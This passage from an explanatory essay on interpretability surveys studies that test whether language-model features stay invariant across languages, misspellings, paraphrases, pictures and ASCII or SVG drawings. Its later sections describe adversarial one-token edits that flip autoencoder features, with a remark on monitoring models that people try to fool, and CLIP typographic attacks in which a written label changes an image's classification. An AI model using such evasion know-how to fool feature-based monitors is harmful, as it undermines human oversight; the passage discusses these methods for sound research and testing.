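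A tester can control for the general dispute without settling it. If the model processes other languages through English words, a feature should make mistakes that only English spelling can explain. For example, Chinese has unrelated names for Cork the city and cork the stopper, so a feature for the city that also fires on the Chinese word for a stopper is probably responding to the English spelling. If it doesn't fire, that counts against its being a detector for the English string alone, though it might still represent the city under a concept shaped by English. Running the same items in a model with a different main language would help to test that.

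### Translated text and models that never met

Training data contains a great deal of translated text, and many pages print a foreign name beside its English equivalent. Templeton and colleagues removed the bracketed English from their test sentences, but the model had probably seen many such brackets in training. It could have learned from them that the Chinese and English names are interchangeable, as it could from a bilingual dictionary, and it would then have a feature for the class of names that translate one another.

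This confound shows up as a feature that does well on translations and famous names but poorly on texts that people wrote independently in each language. The obvious control is to have native speakers write the items from scratch, about subjects that the press in both countries covers separately. Karne's items don't meet this requirement because they are professional translations of the same sentences. A more thorough control is to train separate models, each on one language, so that no model's training data contains names from both languages side by side.

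Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, compared three language models, one each for English, French and Chinese. They gave each model Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince* in its own language, divided into 1,649 matching sentences. The models' activation spaces have no common orientation, so the researchers used half of the sentences to find the rotation that best aligned one space with another. They then measured how well the other half matched. The average correlation was 0.115 above that of untrained models, and it rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers. These values are small, but because each language had its own model, they can't be explained by a pivot language or shared vocabulary inside a single model.

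They went on to compare the models with people. In an existing set of brain scans, 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French speakers had listened to the book in their own language. For each small region v of an English listener's brain, the researchers fitted weights that predict its activity during a sentence s from the English model's vector e for that sentence:

predicted activity of v during s = w_v · e(s)

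They fitted the weights on eight of the nine parts of the book and tested them on the ninth. To test other languages, they compared the prediction from each English sentence with the average brain activity of Chinese or French listeners during the matching sentence in their language. The predictions also worked across languages, and the regions predicted well were nearly the same as those predicted well within one language, with a correlation of 0.974 between the two maps. Accuracy dropped most in areas that process speech sounds, as one would expect if the rest of the match came from meaning.

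Similarity between languages still mattered. Zada and colleagues also tested one multilingual model on translations of the English text into other languages. Translations into Germanic languages predicted English listeners best, and Romance languages did better than others for French listeners. Chinese listeners showed no such pattern, which the researchers suspect is partly because their selection favoured Indo-European languages.

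The study compares whole patterns of activity, so it doesn't show whether any single feature is shared across languages. It also relies on one children's book in careful translations, and the separate training texts may contain material that people had translated from English. Zada and colleagues suggest that the languages converge because their speakers live in a shared world. That is plausible for words such as "mother" and "desert", but convergence doesn't require a real object, because the listeners' brains and the models also converged when processing the same story about a fictional prince from a tiny asteroid.

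### Languages with little training text

Unlike the other confounds, weak coverage of rare languages makes a feature look less invariant than it might with more data. English accounts for roughly 40 to 45 per cent of the pages in a large public collection of web text, Russian for 6 to 7 per cent and Serbian for less than 0.3 per cent, according to figures that Karne cites. He also cites an estimate from Serbia's national internet domain registry that Serbian usage is roughly 70 per cent Latin script and 30 per cent Cyrillic.

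To see how this affects single features, Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose automatic labels described a subject, such as "political leaders". He then counted how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the sentence. The table shows the percentage of failures at four of the model's 62 layers.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
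|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

Failures are more common where training text is scarcer, and the gap widens in later layers. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. A user could not have predicted this from the label. Smaller models of the same family showed the same pattern, but Karne did not test for these failures in other families.

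The comparison between English and Serbian somewhat exaggerates the difference. Karne chose the features because they fired on English and Russian, which gives those languages an advantage, so he describes the gap as an upper limit. The comparison between Serbian's two alphabets doesn't have this bias, because he used neither Serbian version to choose the features. At layer 53, the features failed 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin script (95 per cent interval 1.23 to 1.48). The two versions have the same words in the same order, so the difference can't come from their meaning.

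A feature may fail in a rare language for several reasons. The model may not understand the sentence, which a tester can check by asking it a direct question in that language. The autoencoder may also capture the feature poorly. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English text capture other languages' features weakly or lose them altogether, so the test is worth repeating with one trained on many languages. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs mainly on English, but checked that it could reconstruct activations from other languages. Finally, a broader or narrower feature may have fired in place of the expected one, which Karne did not examine.

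Sometimes the model identifies the subject correctly in Serbian and the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity well, but the feature still doesn't fire. The model must then represent the subject some other way in that language. Like size constancy, the feature's invariance has a limited range, so a description of the feature should name the languages and scripts in which the invariance holds.

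## Testing a feature across spellings, wordings and descriptions

Translation changes letters, words and grammar at once. Within one language, a tester can change them separately to see whether a feature responds to a sequence of letters, a word or what a sentence is about. Swapping two letters in "bridge" changes the spelling but not the word. Using "exposure" in a sentence about poison and then in one about cameras keeps the word but changes the subject. Describing the Golden Gate Bridge without naming it keeps the subject but changes the words.

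### How a model assembles a word from tokens

A tokenizer works from a fixed list of character sequences, most of which are frequent in ordinary text. A common word such as "right" usually has its own entry, but the tokenizer has to build the misspelling "rihgt" from shorter entries, perhaps "ri", "h" and "gt". The model receives an identification number for each token, not the letters. The numbers for "right" and "ri" are no more alike than those for "right" and "Tuesday", so a misspelling that a reader barely notices can change all the numbers the model receives for the word. In most tokenizers, a capital letter or a space before the word also changes the token.

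To recover the word, the model has to combine its pieces using attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At "ri", the word could still be "river" or "rice". At "gt", the heads can bring in information from the earlier pieces and the rest of the sentence, and later layers can then produce much the same activity as for "right". A feature in a middle layer can therefore respond to a misspelt word that shares no token with the correct one.

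A feature may fire at a different token in each spelling. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, checked features whose labels mention coffee and found that those active on "cappuccino" fired only at the token "app". In the misspelling "cappuchino", one coffee feature fired at "ino". A tester who reads the activation at a fixed position can therefore miss a feature that fired a token or two away. Taking the highest activation across the whole item avoids this.

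### A coffee feature that fires on coffins

Ronge and colleagues tested whether results like those for the Golden Gate Bridge feature hold up in an open model. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and a published set of autoencoders with 32,768 features for each layer. Another language model had labelled the features. The researchers chose features by their labels, ran short passages through the model and recorded which tokens made each feature fire.

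Feature 30028 in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee". In a passage that moves from a coffee shop to funerals, it fired on "coff" in both "coffee" and "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues reduced its activity, the model completed a sentence about a burial with "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature in layer 18 with a label about Morocco also fired on "moral" and "morsel". The researchers conclude that these features refer to the tokens "coff" and "mor", not to coffee or Morocco.

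This result could come from a shared token or from shared spelling. If the tokenizer splits both "coffee" and "coffin" after "coff", the feature may just be detecting that shared token. If each word is a single token, the feature must depend on something the model has learned about how its tokens are spelt. A tester can tell which case applies by checking how the tokenizer splits each word. The Morocco feature also fired on tokens that contain only "or", which suggests that one shared token isn't the whole explanation.

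Another feature in the same model, feature 9463 in layer 18, "mentions of coffee and related terms", did much better. It fired on "coffee" and "espresso", and on German and Japanese translations of the same passage. A detector for the letters "coff" would miss "espresso". But the feature also responded to the "off" in "Coffin" when that word stood alone, so spelling still affects it somewhat. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how strong the response is, which is another reason to set a threshold in advance.

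Some of the features responded to a word or phrase instead of letters. One has a label about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it also fired on "exposure" in a sentence about camera settings. Another, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, did not fire on "coffee" by itself. It fired on whatever came after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison".

Ronge and colleagues picked these examples by hand and give no failure rate, but they argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to rely on features for safety. The failures are partly due to poor labelling. "Words containing coff" would have been a fair description of the coffin feature, and one feature in layer 1 does have the label "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". The study gives good reason to distrust a label until somebody has tested it on words with similar letters. It doesn't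 show that features in general follow spelling, since the better coffee feature largely passes.

### One misspelling in code and in prose

Templeton and colleagues made a similar check on a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet and got the opposite result. They wrote a short Python function that should add two variables, "left" and "right", but misspelt the second as "rihgt" in the line that does the addition. Feature 1013764 of their 1-million autoencoder fired almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme.

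To test whether the feature simply detected typing errors, Templeton and colleagues put "rihgt" into directions written in English, and it did not activate. They then tried faulty code without any misspelling. The feature activated on 1/0, which divides by zero, and on a function call meant to print "hello" −1 times. In their dataset, it also activated on programs that overran an array, passed text where an integer belonged, or asserted that 1 equals 2.

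The letters "rihgt" occur in both the program and the directions, but only the program activates the feature, so it does not simply detect those letters. The misspelt variable and the division by zero share no letters, but both activate it. The activating examples have faulty code in common. Templeton and colleagues don't claim that the feature covers every code fault, and they suspect that other features represent particular kinds of error. They report examples rather than counts, so the feature's sensitivity is unknown.

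The feature might instead represent a textual category, code that an error message usually follows. Steering also fits this reading, because the model writes an error message when researchers set the feature high on correct code. The call with −1 counts somewhat against it, because Python runs that call without an error message and prints nothing, since a loop with a negative number of repetitions never starts. But the model may have wrongly expected a message. A better test would use a fault that produces no message, such as a misspelt variable in a part of the program that never runs, or 1/0 in JavaScript, which gives "Infinity" rather than an error.

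Templeton and colleagues found a second code feature that passes a stricter test. It fires on the name of a function that adds numbers. For example, it fires on "bar" when that function adds its two inputs, but not when it multiplies them. In another pair of programs, "foo" adds, "goo" multiplies, and "bar" only passes its inputs to one of them. The feature fires if "bar" calls "foo" but not if it calls "goo". The definition of "bar" contains no plus sign in either program, and the two definitions differ by one letter.

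These results are impressive, but code is a favourable case. The model's input contains both spellings of the variable and everything that makes "bar" an adding function. The feature has to generalise beyond the letters, but it doesn't have to represent anything outside the text, whereas a feature for a bridge would.

### Concept vectors

Invariance can also be tested without an autoencoder. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, looked for activity in the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1 that stays the same whenever a prompt illustrates the same concept. Their ideal is:

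f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t in T

Here x is an input that expresses the concept, f(x) is the network's representation of x, and T is a set of changes that preserve the concept, such as a change of language or format.

The concepts were relations between words, such as antonym (big and small) or category (table and furniture). Each prompt contained five worked examples of one relation, followed by a new word for the model to apply it to. Each relation was presented as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

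An earlier method for finding "function vectors" selects attention heads by their effect on the answer. Researchers copy a head's average output from normal prompts into a run where the examples are scrambled, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes. They then add the outputs of the most effective heads, 20 in the smaller model and 100 in the larger one. The resulting vectors failed the invariance test. Open questions about antonyms gave similar vectors in both languages, but multiple-choice prompts gave similar vectors whatever the relation, apparently because the answer is always a letter.

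Opiełka and colleagues therefore selected heads by how each head groups the prompts, using a method from neuroscience called representational similarity analysis. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were on every pair of prompts. They then calculated the rank correlation between these similarities and a list with a 1 for each pair that shares a concept and a 0 for each pair that doesn't. The following invented figures show how this works for two heads.

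| Pair of prompts | Same concept | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| antonyms in English, antonyms in French | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| categories in English, categories in French | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| antonyms in English, categories in English | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| antonyms in French, categories in French | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| antonyms in English, categories in French | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| antonyms in French, categories in English | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

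Head A groups prompts by concept and scores a correlation of 0.83, the highest possible with this list. Head B groups them by language and scores 0. The researchers summed the outputs of the three highest-scoring heads to get the concept vector.

Concept vectors for one relation had an average similarity of about 0.8 across languages and about 0.7 between open questions and multiple choice. The vectors therefore differed more between formats than between languages. A test that includes ten languages but only encyclopedia sentences could miss differences between formats, so it should also present the subject in a question, a list or a line of dialogue.

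The researchers chose the three heads for grouping prompts by concept, so some of the similarity comes from that selection. Testing the heads on relations and formats that weren't used to choose them would give a fairer figure. However, the method found no stable representation of "previous" or "next". The vectors for these relations grouped prompts by format or by familiar lists such as the days of the week.

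### Paraphrases and small edits

Paraphrase gives the most direct measure of whether a feature survives rewording. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, define the sensitivity of feature i as:

S_i = average, over texts x on which i fires, of P(i fires on a paraphrase of x)

One study compared common and rare features in GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, using autoencoders that keep only the k features with the highest scores. Common features fire on at least half of inputs, and rare ones on between 0.5 and 5 per cent. As the autoencoder grew from 3,072 to 12,288 features and k from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of common features fell from 0.998 to 0.956. The sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, so a rare feature failed to fire on about two paraphrases out of five.

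Like Tian and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as the autoencoder got larger. They varied the number of features and k separately and traced the drop to k. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497 on average, while changing the number of features shifted it by only about two percentage points.

This happens because a larger k puts the cutoff among weak features whose scores are almost equal. A paraphrase shifts all the scores a little, so a feature just above the cutoff can fall below it. In one case, the last of the 128 features kept, only 0.022 above the cutoff, fell to 155th after a paraphrase. Of the active features nearest the cutoff, 94.1 per cent dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6 per cent of those furthest from it.

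A tester who sees a feature stop activating should therefore check its score before the selection step. If the score has barely changed, the failure reflects the autoencoder more than the model. The size of the effect also varies between models. Under the same kind of scaling, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.987 to 0.929 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in Gemma-2-9B it fell from 0.672 to 0.647 when only the number of features grew.

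These figures can't be applied directly to a feature for one landmark. Huang and colleagues averaged the model's activity over all the tokens of a text before measuring sensitivity, which dilutes a response to a single word. They also left out features that fire on less than 0.5 per cent of texts, so even their "rare" group has none that fire on only one text in 10,000.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested a milder change. They had a language model make 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. Across five combinations of model and autoencoder, between 66 and 73 per cent of the active features stayed the same, but none of the individual features the researchers had selected switched on or off. The two results are compatible because, to test for switching off, the researchers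 had selected the features that fired most strongly, which are the furthest from the cutoff. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that such features rarely drop out.

Adversarial edits, which a search algorithm chooses for their effect on the autoencoder, are much more disruptive. Li and colleagues could switch more than 60 per cent of the selected features by changing one token. They also trained simple classifiers on the model's own activations to detect, for example, whether a headline was about business. After the edits, these classifiers missed the subject at most 4.5 percentage points more often, so the broad subject was evidently still present in the model even where the autoencoder's features had changed. This doesn't show that more specific content survived, though, and a one-token edit can change what a text means, as when replacing "foo" with "goo" turned an adding function into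 a multiplying one.

Adversarial edits are a good test of a feature meant for monitoring a model that people may try to fool. They are less suited to deciding what the feature represents, because almost any detector has inputs that defeat it, just as optical illusions fool human vision.

### Descriptions that leave out the name

A paraphrase usually keeps the name of its subject, so a feature that stays active across paraphrases may only be detecting the name. There is less evidence on whether features respond to descriptions that omit the name. Ronge and colleagues recount an example in which Claude 3 Sonnet had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. A feature for California was active, although the sentence doesn't mention California.

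The feature may have fired because the model worked out which state the sentence describes, or just because the sentence names Bryant. He played for the Los Angeles Lakers, so texts about him often mention California. Asking about the state where Bryant was born would separate the two explanations, because he was born in Pennsylvania. The California feature should respond much less to this version if it depends on which state is described, and about as strongly as before if it depends on associations with Bryant's name.

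The same method works for the bridge. "The bridge from San Francisco to Marin County" describes the Golden Gate Bridge, and "the bridge from San Francisco to Oakland" describes the Bay Bridge. The two descriptions share a topic and almost all their words, but they refer to different bridges.

A result is stronger evidence about what a feature represents when the probability of that result differs more between the competing interpretations. The table gives invented probabilities, in per cent, that a feature fires on four kinds of item under each interpretation.

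| Item | One spelling | The name, however spelt | The topic | The bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase that keeps the name | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Misspelling of the name | 5 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Description without the name | 5 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| Similar description of the Bay Bridge | 5 | 5 | 90 | 5 |

Firing on a paraphrase that keeps the name favours none of the interpretations. Firing on a misspelling favours the bridge over one spelling by 80 to 5, or 16 to 1, but doesn't show whether the feature represents the bridge or its name. Firing on a description favours the bridge over its name, also by 16 to 1, but slightly favours the topic over the bridge. Not firing on the similar description of the Bay Bridge then favours the bridge over the topic by 95 to 10. A matched pair of descriptions is therefore the most informative test, because the two results together count against both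 the name and the topic.

When a feature doesn't fire on a description, that is weaker evidence than when it does. With these figures, not firing favours a feature for the name over a feature for the bridge by only 95 to 20, because a feature for the bridge can also fail to fire on a description. The model may not have identified the bridge from the description, or the feature's activation may have fallen just below the autoencoder's cutoff.

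## Testing a feature across text, drawings and images

A feature might fire on the name "Golden Gate Bridge", on a description of the bridge that omits the name, and on a photograph of it. If the photograph contains no text, the three inputs share no spelling, grammar or vocabulary that could explain these responses.

### Claude's features and photographs

Templeton and colleagues report that Claude 3 Sonnet's bridge feature fires on pictures of the bridge. The three other features they examined alongside it, for brain science, transport and tourist attractions, also fire on relevant pictures.

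Some features fire strongly on many pictures regardless of content, so for the picture of the bridge, the researchers left out features that also fired on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature fired most strongly. The table compares the strongest of these remaining features with those that fire most strongly on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge".

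| Rank | On the word "Bridge" | On the picture, after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the Golden Gate Bridge | the Golden Gate Bridge |
| 2 | the word "bridge" in several languages | San Francisco's places and phone numbers |
| 3 | words in phrases with "Golden Gate" | San Francisco's places and phone numbers (a second feature) |
| 4 | "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges | landmarks and nature trails |

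Below the top of each list, the features for the text respond to words and names, while those for the picture respond to a place or a kind of place. If the picture worked only by calling up the bridge's name inside the model, we might expect the feature for phrases with "Golden Gate" near the top of both lists. The lists are weak evidence against this, because they cover only one picture, features for a word are bound to respond strongly to that word, and the name features may be active further down the picture's list.

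The Bay Bridge is a useful control for pictures too, but the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon is a harder one because it is a red suspension bridge that looks much like the Golden Gate Bridge. Like the stool whose image matches that of a distant person, it is a different object with a similar appearance. The tester should set the threshold for pictures using ordinary pictures, because typical activations may differ in size between pictures and text.

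Pictures can also show that a label is too narrow. One of Claude's features fires on text about backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. It also fires on pictures of hidden cameras, jewellery with a concealed USB drive, and advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record typing. Words in the advertisements might set it off, but a hidden camera has little to do with code. These examples share the idea of secrecy rather than a particular object. So a feature can be invariant between text and pictures without representing a particular object, even if the bridge feature does represent one.

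### Only the autoencoder learned from text alone

In their summary, Templeton and colleagues write that the features generalise to images "despite text-only training". They mean that they trained the autoencoder only on activations from text. The Claude 3 models themselves all accept images that users upload, according to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). In it, Anthropic describes training by word prediction and human feedback, but does not explain how or when the models learned from pictures.

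The result is stronger in one way because the autoencoder was trained only on text. Suppose that Claude represented the written bridge along a direction u and the photographed bridge along an unrelated direction v. An autoencoder trained on both text and images could have learned the encoder vector W = u + v, which responds to either, and so merged two separate representations into one feature. Training on text alone would not lead an autoencoder to include v, so its bridge feature would not fire on the photograph. Since the feature does fire, Claude's own activity for the text and for the photograph must overlap.

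This doesn't show that Claude learned to recognise the bridge by reading about it. A model that had read only text would have to rely on what it had read about the bridge's colour, towers and setting. Claude may have had an easier task, because photographs on the web often have captions. If it trained on captioned photographs, it could have learned that pictures of the bridge go with its name, just as it could learn from a bilingual page that two names go together. The pictures would then belong to the same translation class as the bridge's names.

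A tester can make this explanation less likely by using unusual pictures, such as a view from beneath the roadway, a child's drawing or a photograph of the half-built bridge in the 1930s. Anthropic gives August 2023 as the models' knowledge cutoff, so photographs taken after that are unlikely to have been in the training data.

Pictures also help distinguish a feature that represents the bridge from one that represents texts about the bridge, two readings that made identical predictions in the test with five kinds of text. A feature for texts about the bridge should not activate on a photograph. But anyone who favours that reading can widen it to "texts and pictures about the bridge". Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that taking in images is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

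### Halle Berry, Spider-Man and an apple labelled "iPod"

Researchers found this kind of invariance in people before networks. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues published recordings from single cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory. Their subjects were epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. One cell fired when a patient saw photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her or her written name. It also fired for pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not for pictures of other people in that role. Feature tests need this kind of control, which changes the person but keeps the costume the same.

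*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) quotes Quiroga, who described such cells as the end of a process that turns visual shapes into conceptual information tied to memory. The recordings do not show that the brain has one cell for each person. A patient can look at only a limited number of pictures, so the same cell may respond to other people whose pictures were not shown.

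Goh and colleagues found comparable units in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The "Spider-Man" neuron responds to pictures of a spider, of the written word "spider" and of the comic-book hero. The most obvious link between a spider and Spider-Man is the word. Another neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", according to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a post on the same research.

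Because CLIP's image neurons respond to writing, writing can change how it classifies a picture. CLIP turns an image x into a vector I(x) and a caption c into a vector T(c). To classify a picture, a user writes one caption for each possible answer, and CLIP compares them:

s(c) = cos(I(x), T(c))

p(c) = e^(100·s(c)) / (sum of e^(100·s) over all the captions)

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In an invented example, a picture of an apple scores 0.27 with "a photo of an apple" and 0.22 with "a photo of an iPod". The factor of 100 magnifies this small gap, so the apple label gets a probability of about 99 per cent. If somebody sticks a note reading "iPod" on the apple, the scores change to 0.26 and 0.30, and the iPod label gets about 98 per cent.

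OpenAI calls this a typographic attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reproduces examples in which a handwritten note makes CLIP classify an apple as an iPod and the word "pizza" makes it classify a dog as a pizza. Dollar signs on a picture of a poodle activate the finance neuron and lead CLIP to classify the dog as a piggy bank.

The attack helps test whether a unit represents a thing or a word because the picture contains the word without the thing. A unit that fires on an apple with a note reading "iPod" might be detecting the word, but it might also represent the device, since the note mentions one. In that case, the mistake may come later, when CLIP treats the unit's activity as a sign that an iPod is in view. That isn't clearly a mistake by the standard of CLIP's training, since a person writing a caption for this picture might well mention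 the note.

A better test is to put a wrong label on the right object. The table applies this test to the bridge and compares three things a feature might respond to: the bridge's appearance, the name the whole picture (including any writing) most strongly suggests, and the bridge itself.

| Picture | The look | The leading name | The bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge, no writing | fires | fires | fires |
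| Golden Gate Bridge, sign reading "Bay Bridge" | fires | silent | fires |
| Lisbon bridge, no writing | fires | silent | silent |
| Lisbon bridge, sign reading "Golden Gate Bridge" | fires | fires | unclear |

The second picture separates the bridge from its leading name, and the third separates it from its appearance. The tester has to record the feature itself, because the model can answer wrongly while the feature for the object is still active. Where the feature fires in the picture also matters. CLIP's final vector covers the whole image, so the object and the label can interfere with each other, while a model that keeps a separate vector for each patch of the image can respond to both. Words interfere with people's answers too. In the Stroop effect, people are slower to name the colour of ink when the letters spell a different colour, even though they can see the ink's colour.

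### Drawings made of characters

Text can represent pictures. ASCII art arranges letters and punctuation marks into a drawing. SVG code lists shapes for software to draw, such as a circle with its position, radius and colour. A language model can receive either as ordinary tokens, so it needs no components for processing images.

Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, used Claude to draw simple faces in two formats and removed all comments that might identify a face or its parts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature fired on the eyes in both drawings and on prose about eyes in several languages. They found similar features for other body parts and for whole animals, in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting, and they give examples but no success rates.

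The eyes of the ASCII face were "@" signs, which make a good test of whether the feature responds to the character itself or to what it depicts. An "@" alone does not activate the feature, but an "@" that follows the top two lines of a head does. In SVG, a small circle activates the feature only after a larger circle for the face. The feature therefore responds to what the characters depict, and it responds the same way to an "@", a line of code and a sentence about eyes.

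The features also misfire. In a drawing of a dog, the ears and nose partly activated the eye feature. When the researchers moved the mouth's curves away from the eyes in the code, the mouth feature fired most strongly on the dog's red collar. They compare this to people seeing faces in clouds. A rounded red shape could easily be a mouth in another drawing, so the same process may identify mouths correctly in most drawings but not in this one. Burge's account relies on errors of this kind, although calling the response an error assumes that the feature represents mouths.

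A feature's response can also change with the order of the drawing's code, which is a bigger problem for a claim of constancy. In the code for a dog drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes, and no nose feature fired. When the researchers moved the nose below the eyes in the code, one did. Both versions produce the same picture as long as the shapes do not overlap. The response probably changed because the model processes the code from top to bottom and, at the first circle, has too little context to tell what it is. A tester could give the model the code twice and record the features on the second copy, when the whole drawing is already in the context.

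Some rearrangements of the code do change the picture. SVG software paints shapes in the order the code lists them, so a filled face listed after the eyes covers them. Tarng and colleagues found that the eye feature stopped activating when they moved the code for the eyes above the code for the rest of a yellow face. If the yellow circle covered the eyes, the lack of activation was arguably correct. A tester should look at the finished drawing for each version before counting a lack of activation as a failure.

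It is also unclear how much colour matters. Tarng and colleagues report that the colour of the circles affects the eye feature in Haiku, but also that such features are fairly resilient to changes in colour and radius. Both could be true if colour matters only when little else identifies the face. A larger set of drawings could test this. Drawings can also be too hard for the model to recognise. On *ASCIIEval*, a benchmark of ASCII art, commercial models scored above 70 per cent in only some categories, and their accuracy depended on the length of the drawing. As with descriptions, the tester should ask the model what each drawing shows and drop the ones it gets wrong.

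Character drawings also have the problem of captions, because SVG files on the web often contain names for their parts. They also raise a question about distal content. No real eye caused the "@" in the face, so the text and the drawing were not both caused by the same object. At most, the feature represents a kind of thing that the drawing depicts.

### Image encoders joined to text-only models

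A more direct way to find out what text alone can teach a model about pictures is to finish training it on text and then attach an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into vectors. Schwettmann and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a model built in this way. Its text part stayed fixed, its encoder had learned from images without captions, and only the connection between them learned from captioned images:

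h = A·v + c

Here v is the encoder's vector for part of an image, and h is the vector that the text model receives in place of a token. Training determined the values in A and c. The researchers found neurons inside the text model that responded to particular image content. Changing these neurons' activity could remove the corresponding subject from the model's caption.

These neurons stopped changing before the model received any pictures, so they cannot have learned to pair pictures with names. The pairing must come from the linear map that connects the encoder to the model. But a linear map can only rotate, stretch and combine the encoder's directions, so it cannot store a separate rule for every subject. Its success suggests that the two networks, one trained on images and the other on text, had learned to arrange many subjects in partly similar ways. This is better evidence than Claude's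 bridge feature that learning from text can prepare a model to respond to pictures, although it concerns neurons and broad subjects rather than a feature for one landmark.

The response to a picture may take longer to develop than the response to text. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) gave vision-language models, which accept both images and text, matching tasks in the two forms. They then swapped parts of the circuits, the sets of components that carry out each task, between the two forms. Swapping the parts that process the question or produce the answer had little effect on performance, but swapping the parts that process the picture or the text itself lowered it. Activity for pictures came to resemble activity for text only in later layers, too late to have much effect on what followed. Copying the picture activity from later layers back into earlier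 ones closed about a third of the performance gap between the two forms.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) also found that such models combine visual and semantic concepts in stages. A feature in a middle layer may therefore not activate on a picture even though the model recognises the subject a few layers later, so it is worth repeating the test at several depths.

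### What models know about how things look and feel

A feature can respond to every name for a flower even if the model contains little information about what flowers smell like. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested models for this kind of information in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. In their title, "features" means properties of concepts, not directions in a network. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on scales that thousands of people had already used. Some scales covered general properties, such as how exciting a word is. Others covered how much people experience the thing through a particular sense or by moving a particular part of the body.

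The models' ratings mostly agreed well with people's on the general scales, with correlations above 0.5, but less well on the sensory and motor scales. Xu and colleagues also compared each model with individual people and counted the cases in which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Kind of scale | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
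| general | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

All of the sensory and motor cases come from GPT-4. It was trained on images as well as text, and Xu and colleagues found that models with visual training were closer to people on scales related to vision. Training on images can't fully explain the result, because Gemini was also trained on them and has no sensory or motor cases in the table. GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in ways other than its training on images.

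These results come from the models' answers, so they don't show what any feature represents. They do show that invariance and detailed knowledge are separate. A model that lacks sensory knowledge of something may still be able to represent it. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people who had been blind or partially sighted from birth represented colour concepts much as sighted people do.

Models that accept images can still lack the constancies with which Burge began. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* tested 155 models, which on average correctly answered 72 per cent of the questions about shape, 59 per cent of those about colour and 58 per cent of those about size. Scores ranged from below 20 per cent for some small models to above 90 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those two models date from 2024, so the averages probably understate what newer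 models can do. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters.

The researchers suspect that shape was easier because simple geometric shortcuts often give the right answer, whereas judging size requires some representation of three-dimensional space. They leave open whether the models have "functional" constancy, a real invariance to changes such as distance and lighting, or only "correlational" constancy, which reflects the range of pictures in their training data. This is hard to tell with familiar objects, because a model can answer that a distant car is as big as a near one if it has learned that cars don't shrink. An unfamiliar object would be a better test, because the model could work out its size only from cues in the picture.

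Recognising the Golden Gate Bridge from near and far is different from size constancy. The bridge feature might fire on photographs taken from both distances even if the model's estimates of the towers' height were badly wrong. In Burge's terms, the feature would then respond stably to a landmark, which he would not count as a perceptual attribute, without showing any constancy for size or shape.

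### What a word and a picture may have in common

A word and a picture can produce the same response without revealing which part of their processing they share. A picture of a cat might call up the word "cat", the word might call up a visual image, or both might lead to knowledge about cats that is neither verbal nor visual.

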